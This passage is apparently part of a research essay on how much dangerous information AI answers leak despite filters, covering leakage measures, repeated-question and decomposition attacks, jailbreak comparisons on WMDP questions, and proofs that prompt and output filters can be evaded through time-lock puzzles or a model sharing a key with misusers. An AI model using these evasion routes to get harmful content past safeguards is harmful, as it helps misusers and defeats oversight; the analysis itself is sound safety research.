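All of these calculations start from the joint distribution of S and W, which gives the probability of each combination of dangerous and useful facts. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz assume that both the sender and the adversary know this distribution. It is needed even when the editor can't see the dangerous facts. *Information-Theoretic Privacy with General Distortion Constraints* (Kalantari, Kosut and Sankar, 2017) describes the case in which the private data is unavailable but the statistics are still known.

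With personal data, researchers can often estimate these probabilities by counting. Makhdoumi and colleagues tested their method on US census data, which show how often personal characteristics occur together. *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (2024) uses deep learning to extend the approach to face recognition, where a developer can collect many labelled photographs. No comparable dataset exists for useful and dangerous knowledge. Many of the facts are also fixed. A compound is either toxic or not, for example, so a probability can only describe what a particular reader believes before seeing the answer.

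The result of the theorem on zero leakage also depends on what someone chooses to count as part of W. In the 90% example, W has two possible values and the theorem rules out any useful release without leakage. Suppose the developer adds an irrelevant detail to W, such as whether the answer uses British or American spelling, chosen by a coin toss. W now has four possible values and S still has two, so the theorem guarantees that a useful release without leakage exists, but the editor can meet that guarantee by revealing only the spelling.

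Wrong probabilities can also break a guarantee without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer builds the three-answer editor for facts that match 90% of the time, but they match only 80% of the time. The editor still states W whenever the facts differ, which happens twice as often as planned. The average leakage is only about 0.03 bits instead of zero. But whenever the editor states W, a reader who knows the true rate can guess that S is the opposite and be right 69% of the time.

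## Does a guarantee survive prior knowledge and repeated questions?

Suppose an AI system gives two answers of one bit each. The first is R, the result of a fair coin toss. The second is R ⊕ S, where S is a dangerous yes-or-no fact and ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 0 when two bits match and 1 when they differ. As with the two coins in the earlier encryption example, either answer alone reveals nothing about S, but anyone with both can work it out.

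A misuser can get R by asking a second question, or he may have known it before he asked the first. A limit on I(S;A) for each answer doesn't protect S in either case, since both leakages are already zero. The correct total comes from the chain rule for mutual information:

I(S;A₁,A₂) = I(S;A₁) + I(S;A₂|A₁).

The last term is what the second answer reveals to someone who has read the first, and here it is 1 bit. *Residual-Information Generalization Bounds Under Selective Privacy* (2026) uses the same example to prove that measuring the leakage of each release separately cannot replace a running account that measures each release given all the earlier ones.

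### A hint that completes the answer

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010), Dwork and Naor proved that a useful release of statistics cannot meet this standard in general.

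In their example, the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who has heard only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman knows fairly little about her height, but he can work it out once he looks up the average. This is possible even if her own data is not in the database.

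By the theorem, a hint of this kind exists for any useful release. The hint's writer knows the database, and therefore knows W, the useful content that readers will get from the release. The writer condenses W into a shorter string r that looks almost perfectly random to anyone who hasn't seen the release, then publishes the rule for condensing W and S ⊕ r, which combines the secret S and r bit by bit. A reader who has the release can compute r and recover S, but for anyone else S is encrypted with an unknown one-time pad.

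For this to work, W must be hard to predict, which Dwork and Naor measure by min-entropy, −log₂ of the probability of the most likely value. For a secret of ℓ bits, the simplest version of their proof requires a min-entropy of 3ℓ plus a margin. With a 20-bit secret and a margin of 20 bits, 80 bits of unpredictable content are enough. If the secret is otherwise practically impossible to guess, someone with only the hint finds it at most about one time in a thousand, while someone who also has the release always finds it. Noise in the release doesn't prevent this as long as readers still get W roughly right, because the hint's author can choose a rule that yields the same r from slightly different versions of W.

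*Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) points out that the proof requires the useful content to have more min-entropy than the secret. A short answer can't reveal a long secret. More generally, an answer with m possible values can multiply a reader's chance of guessing S by at most m, whatever the reader already knows. A "yes" or "no" can at most double it. This guarantee does survive prior knowledge and repeated questions, since twenty such answers can multiply the chance by at most 2²⁰, about a million. But that is enough to find a 20-bit secret, and a paragraph of ordinary prose has far more than a million possible versions.

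Dwork and Naor concede that the reader in their proof is "arguably contrived", because the hint has to come from someone who already knows the secret. How much their result matters for AI answers depends largely on whether real readers have matching hints. I(S;A) can be small for a typical reader and large for one who has the right textbook. Technical facts depend on one another, so a textbook may supply half of a dangerous fact and a harmless-looking answer may supply the other half, without anyone having planned it.

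### Limiting the added risk

Differential privacy replaced Dalenius's goal with a different comparison. According to *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017), Dwork and three colleagues presented the first version in March 2006 under another name, and the present name appeared that July. Dwork, in *Differential Privacy*, wanted to measure the increased risk that people run by taking part in a database. Let D₁ and D₂ be two databases that differ by one person's record. A randomised release is ε-differentially private if, for every set E of possible releases,

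Pr[the release from D₁ is in E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[the release from D₂ is in E].

Terry Gross's height may still come out, but it would have been almost as likely to come out without her record. The guarantee limits the effect of her data, not what readers end up knowing, so side information cannot break it. It also extends to repeated releases. If n releases each satisfy the definition with ε, together they satisfy it with nε.

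Suppose a database lists the people who have a certain disease, and its owner publishes their number with enough random noise for ε = 0.5. A reader who knows everyone else's status and thinks one remaining person is equally likely to be on or off the list can become at most 62% confident that the person is on it. If the disease is so contagious that either all ten members of a household have it or none do, a reader who starts at even odds for the household can reach odds of up to e⁵, or about 148 to 1. With the usual kind of noise, the reader can tell whether the household has the disease about 96% of the time. Dwork and Naor expect such limits to weaken as the group grows, because the release is meant to inform people about large groups.

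In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued from cases like this that nobody can guarantee both privacy and usefulness without assuming something about how the data were generated. If a release is precise enough to tell some possible databases apart, some prior beliefs tie a sensitive fact to that difference. A reader with those beliefs starts at even odds on the fact and ends up almost certain. Any belief that links the secret to what the release shows, such as that the disease spreads through whole households, can do this without a specially written hint.

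A developer could try to protect dangerous knowledge in the same way, by applying differential privacy to the documents from which a model learns. Suppose the developer trains a model with ε = 0.1 for each document. If a dangerous method appears in only one document, its presence changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 1.11. If it appears in 100 documents, the factor can be as large as e¹⁰, about 22,000, which is no protection in practice. General knowledge by its nature appears in many documents, and differential privacy is designed to let such knowledge through.

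Dwork and Naor's theorem applies if one instead compares a misuser who has access to the model with one who doesn't. This comparison seems a natural way to define the risk that an AI company adds, but it is Dalenius's goal with "model" in place of "database". Differential privacy avoids the theorem by comparing databases with and without one person's record. That approach doesn't carry over to a fact about chemistry, which isn't tied to any one person's record.

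*Rethinking Disclosure Prevention* offers another reply to the height example. Someone who knows how women's heights are distributed can predict Terry Gross's height without the database, so the paper does not count learning her height from an accurate average as a breach. This reply is reasonable when the secret is about one person and the release is about a population, but it does not help when the fact about the population is itself dangerous.

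Dwork and Naor also explain why encryption can succeed where their databases fail. An encrypted message has a recipient with a key and an eavesdropper without one, but with a public database the user and the adversary are "one and the same". The same is true of a chatbot that answers anyone.

### Measuring what a misuser infers

Glukhov and colleagues built their framework around what a reader can infer, and they distinguish two kinds of adversary. A security adversary wants to make the model produce a forbidden text, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants to answer a forbidden question and will use any text that helps. His success is measured by how much his confidence in the correct answer increases.

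If his belief in the correct answer was p₀ before the exchange and is p₁ after it, the impermissible information leakage is

p₁ log₂(p₁/p₀).

The logarithm alone is the same for a rise from 10% to 90% as for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, since both multiply the belief by nine. Weighting it by p₁ gives about 2.85 bits for the first rise and 0.03 bits for the second. If several answers are forbidden, the measure adds up their contributions.

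Unlike mutual information, this measure counts only forbidden conclusions. When a misuser becomes certain of a permitted answer, the measure does not increase, even if the answer is wrong. A model that lied convincingly about every dangerous subject would therefore score well, which may be acceptable for safety but would be bad for honest users with related questions.

A defence meets their standard, which they call information censorship, if the expected leakage over k answers stays below a limit for every choice of questions and every set of prior beliefs on a list. Since it is impractical to check every combination of questions, they look for a bound based on single answers. In the notation of mutual information, if each answer alone leaks at most ε bits, then

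I(S;A₁,…,A_k) ≤ kε + Σ I(A_j; A₁,…,A_{j−1} | S), with j running from 2 to k.

The sum is the dependence term. It measures how much the answers reveal about each other to someone who already knows S. For two answers, the exact relation is

I(S;A₁,A₂) = I(S;A₁) + I(S;A₂) + I(A₁;A₂|S) − I(A₁;A₂).

For R and R ⊕ S, the first two terms are zero. Someone who knows S can work out either answer from the other, so the third term is 1 bit. Without S, the answers are independent, so the last term is zero. The total is 0 + 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

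Glukhov and colleagues explain that the dependence term is zero if S determines every answer or if the answers are independent once S is known. The leakages then add up to at most kε. Real answers about one subject are unlikely to meet either condition, because they share many details besides the dangerous fact. The bound can also be far above the actual leakage. If a system gives the same 100-bit description twice, and it is unrelated to S, the dependence term is 100 bits but the actual leakage is zero.

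The inequality always holds for mutual information, but Glukhov and colleagues state it for their own measure, where it can fail. Suppose a reader thinks a forbidden claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, two answers are independent coin tosses, and if it is false, they always differ. Each answer alone reveals nothing, and the answers are independent when the claim is true, so the bound is zero. But the two answers match a quarter of the time, and the reader then knows that the claim is true. The expected leakage is about 0.10 bits. The proof drops a term that is never negative when averaged over all conclusions but can be negative when only the forbidden ones are included.

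A company could avoid the dependence term by measuring each answer's leakage to a reader who has seen all the earlier ones, as in the chain rule. To do this, it needs to know which answers the reader has seen. Glukhov and colleagues assume that a misuser can ask questions in separate conversations, so the defence cannot rely on knowing this history.

### Answering at random

The first version of their paper includes a defence that meets the standard, adapted from a method for asking sensitive questions in surveys. With probability t, the system returns its real answer. Otherwise it returns a safe reply, such as an empty message. If the most that any real answer could leak is L bits, the system can keep the expected leakage per answer within ε by setting

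t = min(ε/L, 1).

Suppose L is 2 bits, which is what a reader gains when an answer picks out the right one of four options he thought equally likely. Let the company allow 0.5 bits in total over 10 questions, and assume that the dependence term is zero. Each question then gets 0.05 bits, so

t = 0.05/2 = 0.025.

The system gives a real answer 2.5% of the time, so an honest user has to ask 40 questions on average to get one. If a safe reply is worth nothing to her, she gets 2.5% of the benefit she would get if every answer were real.

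The limit on what the misuser learns protects less than "0.5 bits" suggests, because it applies to an average. Over 10 questions he has a 22% chance of getting at least one real answer, and a single real answer may reveal the full 2 bits. He may also repeat one question until the system answers it. If the system makes a fresh random choice each time, he has a 90% chance of getting a real answer within 91 attempts.

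The company could shrink the allowance with each question so that the total stays below a fixed limit. *Residual-Information Generalization Bounds* gives the calculation. If each allowance is 90% of the one before, their sum never exceeds ten times the first. Starting from 0.05 bits, the total stays within 0.5 bits however many questions a person asks. But the expected number of real answers is then at most 0.5/2 = 0.25, so an honest user has at most a one in four chance of getting one.

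A cleverer defence might do better than random silence, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the useful information that any defence meeting their standard can release. They extend the bound of H(W|S) + ε by adding whatever the answer reveals about permitted conclusions, which their measure of leakage leaves out. They also take the lowest value over all forbidden questions and all prior beliefs on the list. As a result, one forbidden fact that nearly determines W can limit how useful an answer can be, even if W is unrelated to a thousand other forbidden facts.

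### What do the assumptions leave out?

The random defence works only if the misuser learns nothing from a safe reply. That is true when the system withholds answers at random, but existing filters withhold them based on content. Suppose a misuser thinks there is a 50% chance that a compound has a dangerous use, and a filter withholds the answer 90% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't. When the filter withholds the answer, he can be 90% sure that the compound has a dangerous use. A company that applied the random defence only to dangerous subjects would likewise reveal which subjects it considered dangerous.

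The result also depends on which readers the company lists, because L is the largest leakage to any of them. In the example above, the reader gave the right option a probability of 25%. If the list also includes a misinformed reader who gave it 1%, a truthful answer that convinces him leaks log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and t falls to about 0.75%. If the list includes readers with every possible belief, L has no upper limit and the system can never answer.

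An expert who already gave the right option a 50% probability learns only 1 bit from the answer. He therefore counts as a smaller risk under this measure, although an expert may be the person best able to use the answer. If all readers were like him, the company could answer 5% of the time.

A list of readers' beliefs about S is not enough to protect it. Two readers may both give S even odds, but if only one of them knows R, that reader learns S from R ⊕ S. To protect S from both, the company would have to list what readers know about everything connected with S, and Dwork and Naor's theorem shows that for each useful answer there is a possible reader whose knowledge would defeat the protection.

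The theorem about k answers also assumes that the questions are fixed in advance, but a misuser can choose each question after seeing the last reply. The guarantee could cover this case by requiring the limit to hold for every state of knowledge the misuser could reach along the way. R ⊕ S would then again count as a one-bit leak, and any limit below one bit would forbid it.

### A measurement

Glukhov and colleagues used models from 2024 to test how much a misuser could infer. A small language model played the misuser. It answered multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark before and after exchanging at most six messages with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. Filters checked the questions sent to the larger model and its replies. The first version of the paper used 35 biology questions and 64 chemistry questions that a filter had flagged as unsafe.

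The researchers compared two approaches. In one, the small model learned what it could from replies to related questions. In the other, it used an existing jailbreak method, which tries to get a forbidden answer past the safeguards. The table gives the average leakage per question with its standard error.

| Small model | Approach | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Related questions | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 |
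| Mistral 7B | Jailbreak | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Related questions | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreak | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 |

In biology, related questions leaked about twice as much as the jailbreak with Mistral. The difference in chemistry could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). With Llama as the small model, both differences were statistically significant.

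The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, so the leakage figures could be in bits or nats (the unit based on natural logarithms). For a single question with four options that began at 25% each, a leakage of 0.95 would mean that belief in the right option rose to about 67% if the unit is bits, or 81% if it is nats. A leakage of 0.43 would mean a rise to about 47% or 55%, respectively.

The 2025 version by Glukhov and colleagues uses more questions (126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity) and four larger models, including one trained with unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Asking related questions again drew out more information than the jailbreak on average, even with unlearning, but it often failed when the answer to the forbidden question was an isolated fact.

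These results support the claim that a filter can approve every reply while the replies together help a reader towards a forbidden answer. They are weaker evidence of how dangerous this is, because experts did not consider the WMDP questions explicitly dangerous knowledge, and a real misuser does not have four options to choose from. The models and filters are also two years old.

### How many questions does a leak take?

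Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, approach repeated questions from the other direction and ask how many a misuser needs. If each reply reveals I bits about his target and he accepts a probability ε of failure, they put the minimum at

log₂(1/ε)/I.

Halving the leakage per reply would double the number of questions. Cutting the permitted failure rate from 1% to 0.01% would also only double it.

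The formula is wrong as a strict minimum on the number of replies, and its proof misuses Fano's inequality. One truthful reply to a yes-or-no question reveals 1 bit and answers it fully, but the formula gives a minimum of ten replies for a failure rate of one in a thousand. The formula's minimum can also be too high when replies are noisy. If each reply is right 55% of the time, it reveals about 0.0072 bits, and the formula gives about 920 replies for a 1% failure rate, but a majority vote over about 540 independent replies is enough. A misuser who stops as soon as he is 99% sure needs only about 225 on average.

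The formula is better read as a rule about proportions, for weak and noisy replies. The paper also has a version for secrets with many possible values, which is sound if the replies are independent once the secret is known. For K equally likely values, the misuser needs at least

((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1)/I

replies. For a six-digit code, a 1% failure rate and half a bit per reply, that is 38 replies. But a longer form of the opening example breaks this version as well. Let S be a 20-bit secret and R a string of 20 coin tosses. The replies R and R ⊕ S are not independent once S is known. Each of them reveals zero bits about S, so the formula requires infinitely many replies, and two are enough.

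Kaneko and Baldwin tested the proportions on seven models with three kinds of attack, such as extracting a model's hidden instructions. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the number of attempts needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage. An attacker who saw only the answers needed about a thousand attempts. This dropped to about a hundred when the attacker also saw the probabilities that the model gave to its words, and to a few dozen when the attacker saw its written reasoning. A company can hide both the probabilities and the reasoning with little loss to most users. However, the researchers measured leakage about whether an attack would work or what a hidden text contained, not leakage of dangerous knowledge about the world.

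### Leakage across sessions

Most research on leakage over many sessions concerns private data, where the user has a secret that the AI provider might infer. The mathematics of repeated releases is the same as for dangerous information, and some of the studies use secrets whose true values are known, which makes their measurements easier to interpret.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 interactions among AI agents for up to 20 steps and recorded when each protected value was first disclosed. Average disclosure rose from 0.020 after one step to 0.321 after twenty, but most of the leakage came early, with 188 of the 311 first disclosures occurring between the first step and the third. The study found no evidence of sustained accumulation, although 69 values were disclosed during the last ten steps.

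Leakage did accumulate in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The study used fictional small firms that repeatedly ask a cloud model about the same prices and costs, disguising the numbers each time. One method uses a secret random rule to replace the numbers with others in the same order. An attacker who knew the method and the typical margins in each industry could estimate a firm's profit margin to within five percentage points 25.0% of the time from a single question, and 59.4% of the time after 16 questions, each with a fresh secret rule.

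Using a fresh rule for each question gives the attacker another independent view of the same number, and he can combine the views. A simpler disguise multiplies a price by a random factor between 0.1 and 10. After one question, the highest price consistent with the answer is 100 times the lowest. After 16 questions with fresh factors, the highest is typically about 1.7 times the lowest, according to Li and colleagues' formula. If the firm reuses one factor, the attacker learns nothing new by repeating the question. With the order-preserving method, the same attacker recovered 29.4 percentage points more of the margins from fresh rules than from a single reused one.

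The random defence has the same weakness and the same remedy. A company could make its random choice once for each question and reuse it, so asking 91 times would help an attacker no more than asking once. But the company would have to recognise the same question when it is reworded, and the remedy would not protect against different questions that bear on the same fact.

A leakage budget also covers different questions. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, designed a ledger for a small model that reads a private document on the user's device while a cloud model helps write the answer. Each word counts against the budget according to how far the document shifts the word's probability from a public reference, and the amounts for separate answers add up. With a budget of 4 nats (about 5.8 bits) per answer, the cloud provider's chance of guessing a random six-digit code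 from one answer is at most 34%. The same formula gives a limit of about 63% after two answers and 89% after three, but no limit after four.

Accuracy also falls when the ledger's budget is strict. On mathematics problems whose numbers the cloud model could not see, a small model's accuracy rose from 41% to 83% when the budget was unlimited. Those answers used 52 to 72 nats on average. With a budget of 16 nats or less, accuracy stayed close to what the cloud model achieved without the numbers.

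Leakage budgets are simplest when the secrets are independent. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives a limit on the total leakage of a chain of AI agents from a limit on each agent, and assumes that the agents' secrets are independent. Dangerous facts about one subject are rarely independent, because learning how one step of a process works often narrows down what the next could be.

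A system that limits disclosure with a fixed budget has to stop answering once the budget is used up. *PlanTwin* (2026) describes a gatekeeper that lets a cloud model plan tasks from partial descriptions of private objects. Each new detail uses part of a total budget τ, which guarantees that the number of objects fitting the description shrinks by a factor of at most e^τ. With a budget of 3, at least 49 of 1,000 candidates remain. After 58 tasks, the gatekeeper had withdrawn several objects from the cloud model's view.

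A company that kept such a budget for a dangerous subject would have to cut off honest users in the same way and recognise each person from one session to the next. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a monitor unable to link a person's requests cannot stop a persistent misuser without refusing many honest users, unless it has another source of evidence or control.

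## What changes when filters and misusers have limited computing power?

The theory of secrecy capacity assumes that everyone has unlimited computing power. The eavesdropper can study his signal for as long as he likes, and in many of the proofs the sender and the recipient search codebooks too large for any computer to store. Real people and filters have limited computing power, so a text can contain information that they cannot extract, as with everyday encryption. For example, the product of two secret 1,000-bit prime numbers determines both primes, but no publicly known method can find them on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time.

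If a misuser lacks the computing power to extract the dangerous fact from an answer, the answer may be safe even though I(S;A) is large. But if a filter lacks the computing power to recognise a harmful request that the model can recognise, it will let the request through.

Cryptographers describe limits on computing power with the concept of computational indistinguishability. Two sources of text are computationally indistinguishable if no program with a given amount of time can identify a text's source noticeably more often than by tossing a coin. A program with more time may be able to tell them apart easily.

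### Requests that a filter cannot recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, apply this concept to filters that check prompts, the requests users send to a model. Their main theorem starts with any program G that writes harmless prompts, as long as the prompts are varied enough to be hard to predict. It states that there is another program G′, about as fast as G, and a language model M′ such that

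- prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful answers
- no filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish prompts written by G′ from prompts written by G.

The filter's developer may query the model while training the filter, but the filter, when in use, has no access to the model's internal workings. The filter must also accept most harmless prompts, since otherwise it could block everything. If it accepts 99% of the prompts from G, and its acceptance rates for G and G′ differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, then it accepts at least 98.9% of the prompts from G′.

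The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working at once. In the original version, from 1996, the solver has to find the result of squaring a number many times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n.

For example, if n is 77 and the starting number is 2, squaring ten times and taking the remainder after division by 77 each time gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can replace this exponent with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4, and get 2⁴ = 16 straight away. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits, and only the person who made the puzzle knows the factors of n.

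M′ has enough time to solve such puzzles, unlike a much faster filter. Ball and colleagues prove that if a fast filter could separate the two sources of prompts, it could also learn something about a puzzle's solution sooner than the assumption allows.

They also prove results for more powerful filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the misuser through a secret or public key. With that cooperation, every filter that runs in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the input's length) fails under standard cryptographic assumptions. For a single prompt and a secret key as long as the prompt, the result needs no assumption about computing power, for the same reason that Shannon's perfect secrecy needs none.

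A filter that rewrites prompts faces a similar difficulty. Ball and colleagues connect it to watermarks, hidden statistical marks that show which model wrote a text. If some watermark survives a certain class of edits, then for some model there are harmful prompts that get past a filter that makes only those edits.

### Answers whose harm is hard to judge

An output filter has more information, because it sees both the prompt and the answer. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a revised version of their work, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that this isn't always enough. For every model M and prompt x, there are a model M′, about as fast as M, and a measure of harm that rates the answers of M′ to harmful prompts as harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish these answers from M's answers to x. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

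The measure of harm represents an answer's eventual consequences in the world. Neither the model nor the filter has access to it, and calculating it may take far longer than either can run. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the business exclude clients with certain characteristics. They acknowledge that if harm were easy to recognise, an output filter would be trivial to build.

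The theorem is therefore less worrying for many dual-use answers than it sounds. A misuser who wants instructions has to be able to read them, so even if his request got past a prompt filter, an output filter with the same information and computing time could read them too. The theorem applies better to a malicious model whose plans have consequences that nobody can foresee. But a misuser can defeat an output filter if he has information it lacks, such as the key to a coded answer.

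### Can a filter judge what a text means?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had earlier studied coded answers in *LLM Censorship* (2023), as part of a broader argument against filters that judge a text's meaning. The argument begins with programs because language models can write code. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

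No filter can always determine whether a program would delete a user's files. For any program P that never touches the files, we can build a new program that runs P and then deletes them. The new program deletes the files exactly when P finishes, so a filter that always worked could be used to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

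Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to real computers, because memory and the length of model answers are limited. They point out that judging what programs do is still hard in practice, as the long struggle to detect computer viruses shows.

The second theorem covers texts of limited length. It assumes the model can put its answer into any code the user specifies, and the filter doesn't know which codes the user can read. An encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. Under these conditions, the filter must allow every text or none. If it allowed only some texts, there would be a code in which an allowed text, say "The weather is fine", stands for a forbidden recipe. The user might know this code, so the filter would have to forbid "The weather is fine" too, and likewise every other text it allows.

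This proof counts codes that would be useless to a misuser the same as useful ones. A code that turns four words into a page-long recipe has to contain the recipe, so a misuser who knows the code already has the recipe. If he has a list of 1,000 recipes and the four words identify which one to use, he learns at most about 10 bits. To get a recipe he has never seen, he needs a general code, such as ordinary encryption. A filter can refuse to release text that looks encrypted, but the theorems of Ball and colleagues show that coded text doesn't have to look unusual.

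The second theorem also assumes that the filter checks only the answer. A filter that also checks the request may find the instructions for the code there. The filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++* evaluates the request and answer together. Glukhov and colleagues object that when a request contains a program, it may be impossible to know the program's result without running it. They mention that releasing only answers from an approved list would be safe but restrictive.

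Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, extend the argument from Rice's theorem to agents, AI systems that write and run programs. They call a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous programs. They prove that no guardrail can be both if "dangerous" covers every program that behaves the same way as some known dangerous one. They also prove that any algorithm that predicts whether agents are safe is wrong about at least one agent, which runs the algorithm on itself and does the opposite of the prediction.

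With limits on memory and running time, safety becomes decidable but remains impractical to check. Franco and Gershenson show that checking it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Experts believe such problems can take exponentially long to solve. One could run the agent until it stops or returns to an earlier state, but an agent that remembers 100 numbers, each with 1,000 possible values, has 10³⁰⁰ possible states.

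These results rule out perfect guardrails but still allow useful ones. A guardrail can be sound by blocking everything or complete by blocking nothing, and the filters in use fall somewhere between. The results are also about programs, while most dual-use answers are explanations in ordinary language. Franco and Gershenson say that a chatbot leading a person to do something dangerous is mathematically analogous, with the person in place of the computer. The analogy is weak, because people don't carry out every instruction they read.

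### How much do the theorems rule out?

Ball and colleagues prove that there is a model for which every fast prompt filter fails, not that every model is like this. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* goes too far in saying that the results "should always hold for any filter-based alignment system". Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that someone who can't look inside a model can't rule out that it is of this kind, so an external filter would have to work for all models. They also note that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had seemed only theoretical.

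The theorem therefore doesn't show how often an existing filter fails on an existing model, and a company that trained its own model has some reason to think the model doesn't solve hidden puzzles. But a government or a customer that can only send queries to a model can't get a guarantee by adding a small filter. For this reason, Ball and colleagues want auditors to have access to the model's internals.

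The main theorem does not apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model, because that filter can solve the same puzzles. Most filters are much smaller than the models they protect. Llama Guard 4, a filter made by Meta, has about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than the leading models have. A larger filter would cost more and delay every answer. Ball and colleagues add that a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model, and that someone would then have to make the filter safe.

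The claim about replacement is questionable, because solving a time-lock puzzle takes time, not intelligence, and a slow filter might be poor at answering questions. Cost is a more serious obstacle. The harmful prompts in the theorem look like harmless ones, so a company would have to run the slow filter on every prompt to catch them. A slower filter also doesn't help when the misuser and the model share a key, or when the harm of an answer is too hard to calculate.

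The theorems cover only external filters. A check inside the model is another way to avoid the gap in computing power. One example is Wybitul's untested design, in which the model has to switch on a separate module to use restricted knowledge.

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), Villa, Kohno and colleagues define the adversary more precisely by describing security as a game in which the adversary has stated powers, such as seeing the model's internals, tampering with its training data or adding text to its input. A system is secure if no efficient adversary with those powers has more than a negligible chance of success. A developer might then prove that a system is secure against people who can only send it text, even if it would fail against someone who could tamper with its training data.

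This would exclude some of the models in Ball and colleagues' theorems, such as one that a saboteur has trained to share a secret key with misusers, but not a model that was unsafe from the start. It therefore limits the scope of the theorems without refuting them.

Villa and colleagues also prove that designers can split a system's goal into helpfulness and harmlessness and treat the two separately. This result is compatible with Ball and colleagues' conclusion that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, because a proof that secure parts can form a secure system doesn't show that every part exists. Ball and colleagues prove that one candidate for the harmlessness part, a fast external filter, cannot work for all models.

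The framework also takes the definitions of helpful and harmless as given, although Villa and colleagues doubt that anyone can turn them into an algorithm. For example, if a user asks which meeting is next and an assistant replies "the one after the current meeting", the answer is correct and harmless but useless.

All the theorems based on time-lock puzzles also depend on unproven assumptions. benwr (2026), in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, points out that basically no problem has been proven hard in the way cryptography requires. Ball and colleagues note that quantum computers would break the repeated-squaring puzzle, though newer puzzles may resist them. If all time-lock puzzles turned out to be easy, the main theorem would no longer be a reason to doubt prompt filters. The same kind of discovery could undermine methods that protect dangerous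 information from people with limited computing power.

### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

One of these methods is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a prover convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the prover claims to know how to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. She swaps the three colours at random and seals each country's colour in a separate envelope. The verifier chooses a border and opens the envelopes for the two countries on either side. She then swaps the colours again, seals new envelopes and lets him choose another border.

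If the map has 100 borders and no valid colouring exists, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides, so each round has at least a 1% chance of exposing the false claim. The chance that the false claim survives 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the claim is true, the verifier sees only two different random colours each round, which he could have picked himself, so he learns nothing about the colouring.

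On a computer, a cryptographic commitment replaces the envelope. It hides a value and prevents the prover from changing it later. No commitment can do both if the reader and the prover both have unlimited computing power. If it hides the value completely, it must be consistent with every possible value, so a prover with unlimited computing power could open it to show any value she chose. For a dangerous fact, it is safer to rely on limits to the prover's computing power than to the reader's, because a later breakthrough might then let people forge new proofs but would not reveal the secrets behind old ones.

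*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a program has a flaw. Publishing the details of a flaw puts users at risk, but if only the software's maker is told, it may ignore the problem. Cheesecloth turns the program's public source code into a logical circuit that accepts a secret input only if that input triggers a certain type of flaw. The person who found the flaw then proves that she knows an input the circuit accepts, without revealing it.

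Cuéllar and colleagues proved that old versions of three widely used pieces of software had flaws. One flaw was Heartbleed, which made the encryption software OpenSSL leak private data. The claim being proved includes which program has a flaw and what type it is, so the verifier still learns both. This may help an attacker decide where to look.

DARPA (2021), a US military research agency, described a similar use, in which a researcher convinces a software maker that a bug exists without revealing so much that she loses her reward. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) extends the idea to programs on a blockchain. The proof can show the state of the blockchain before an attack and after it, for example with the money gone, while hiding the transactions that caused the change.

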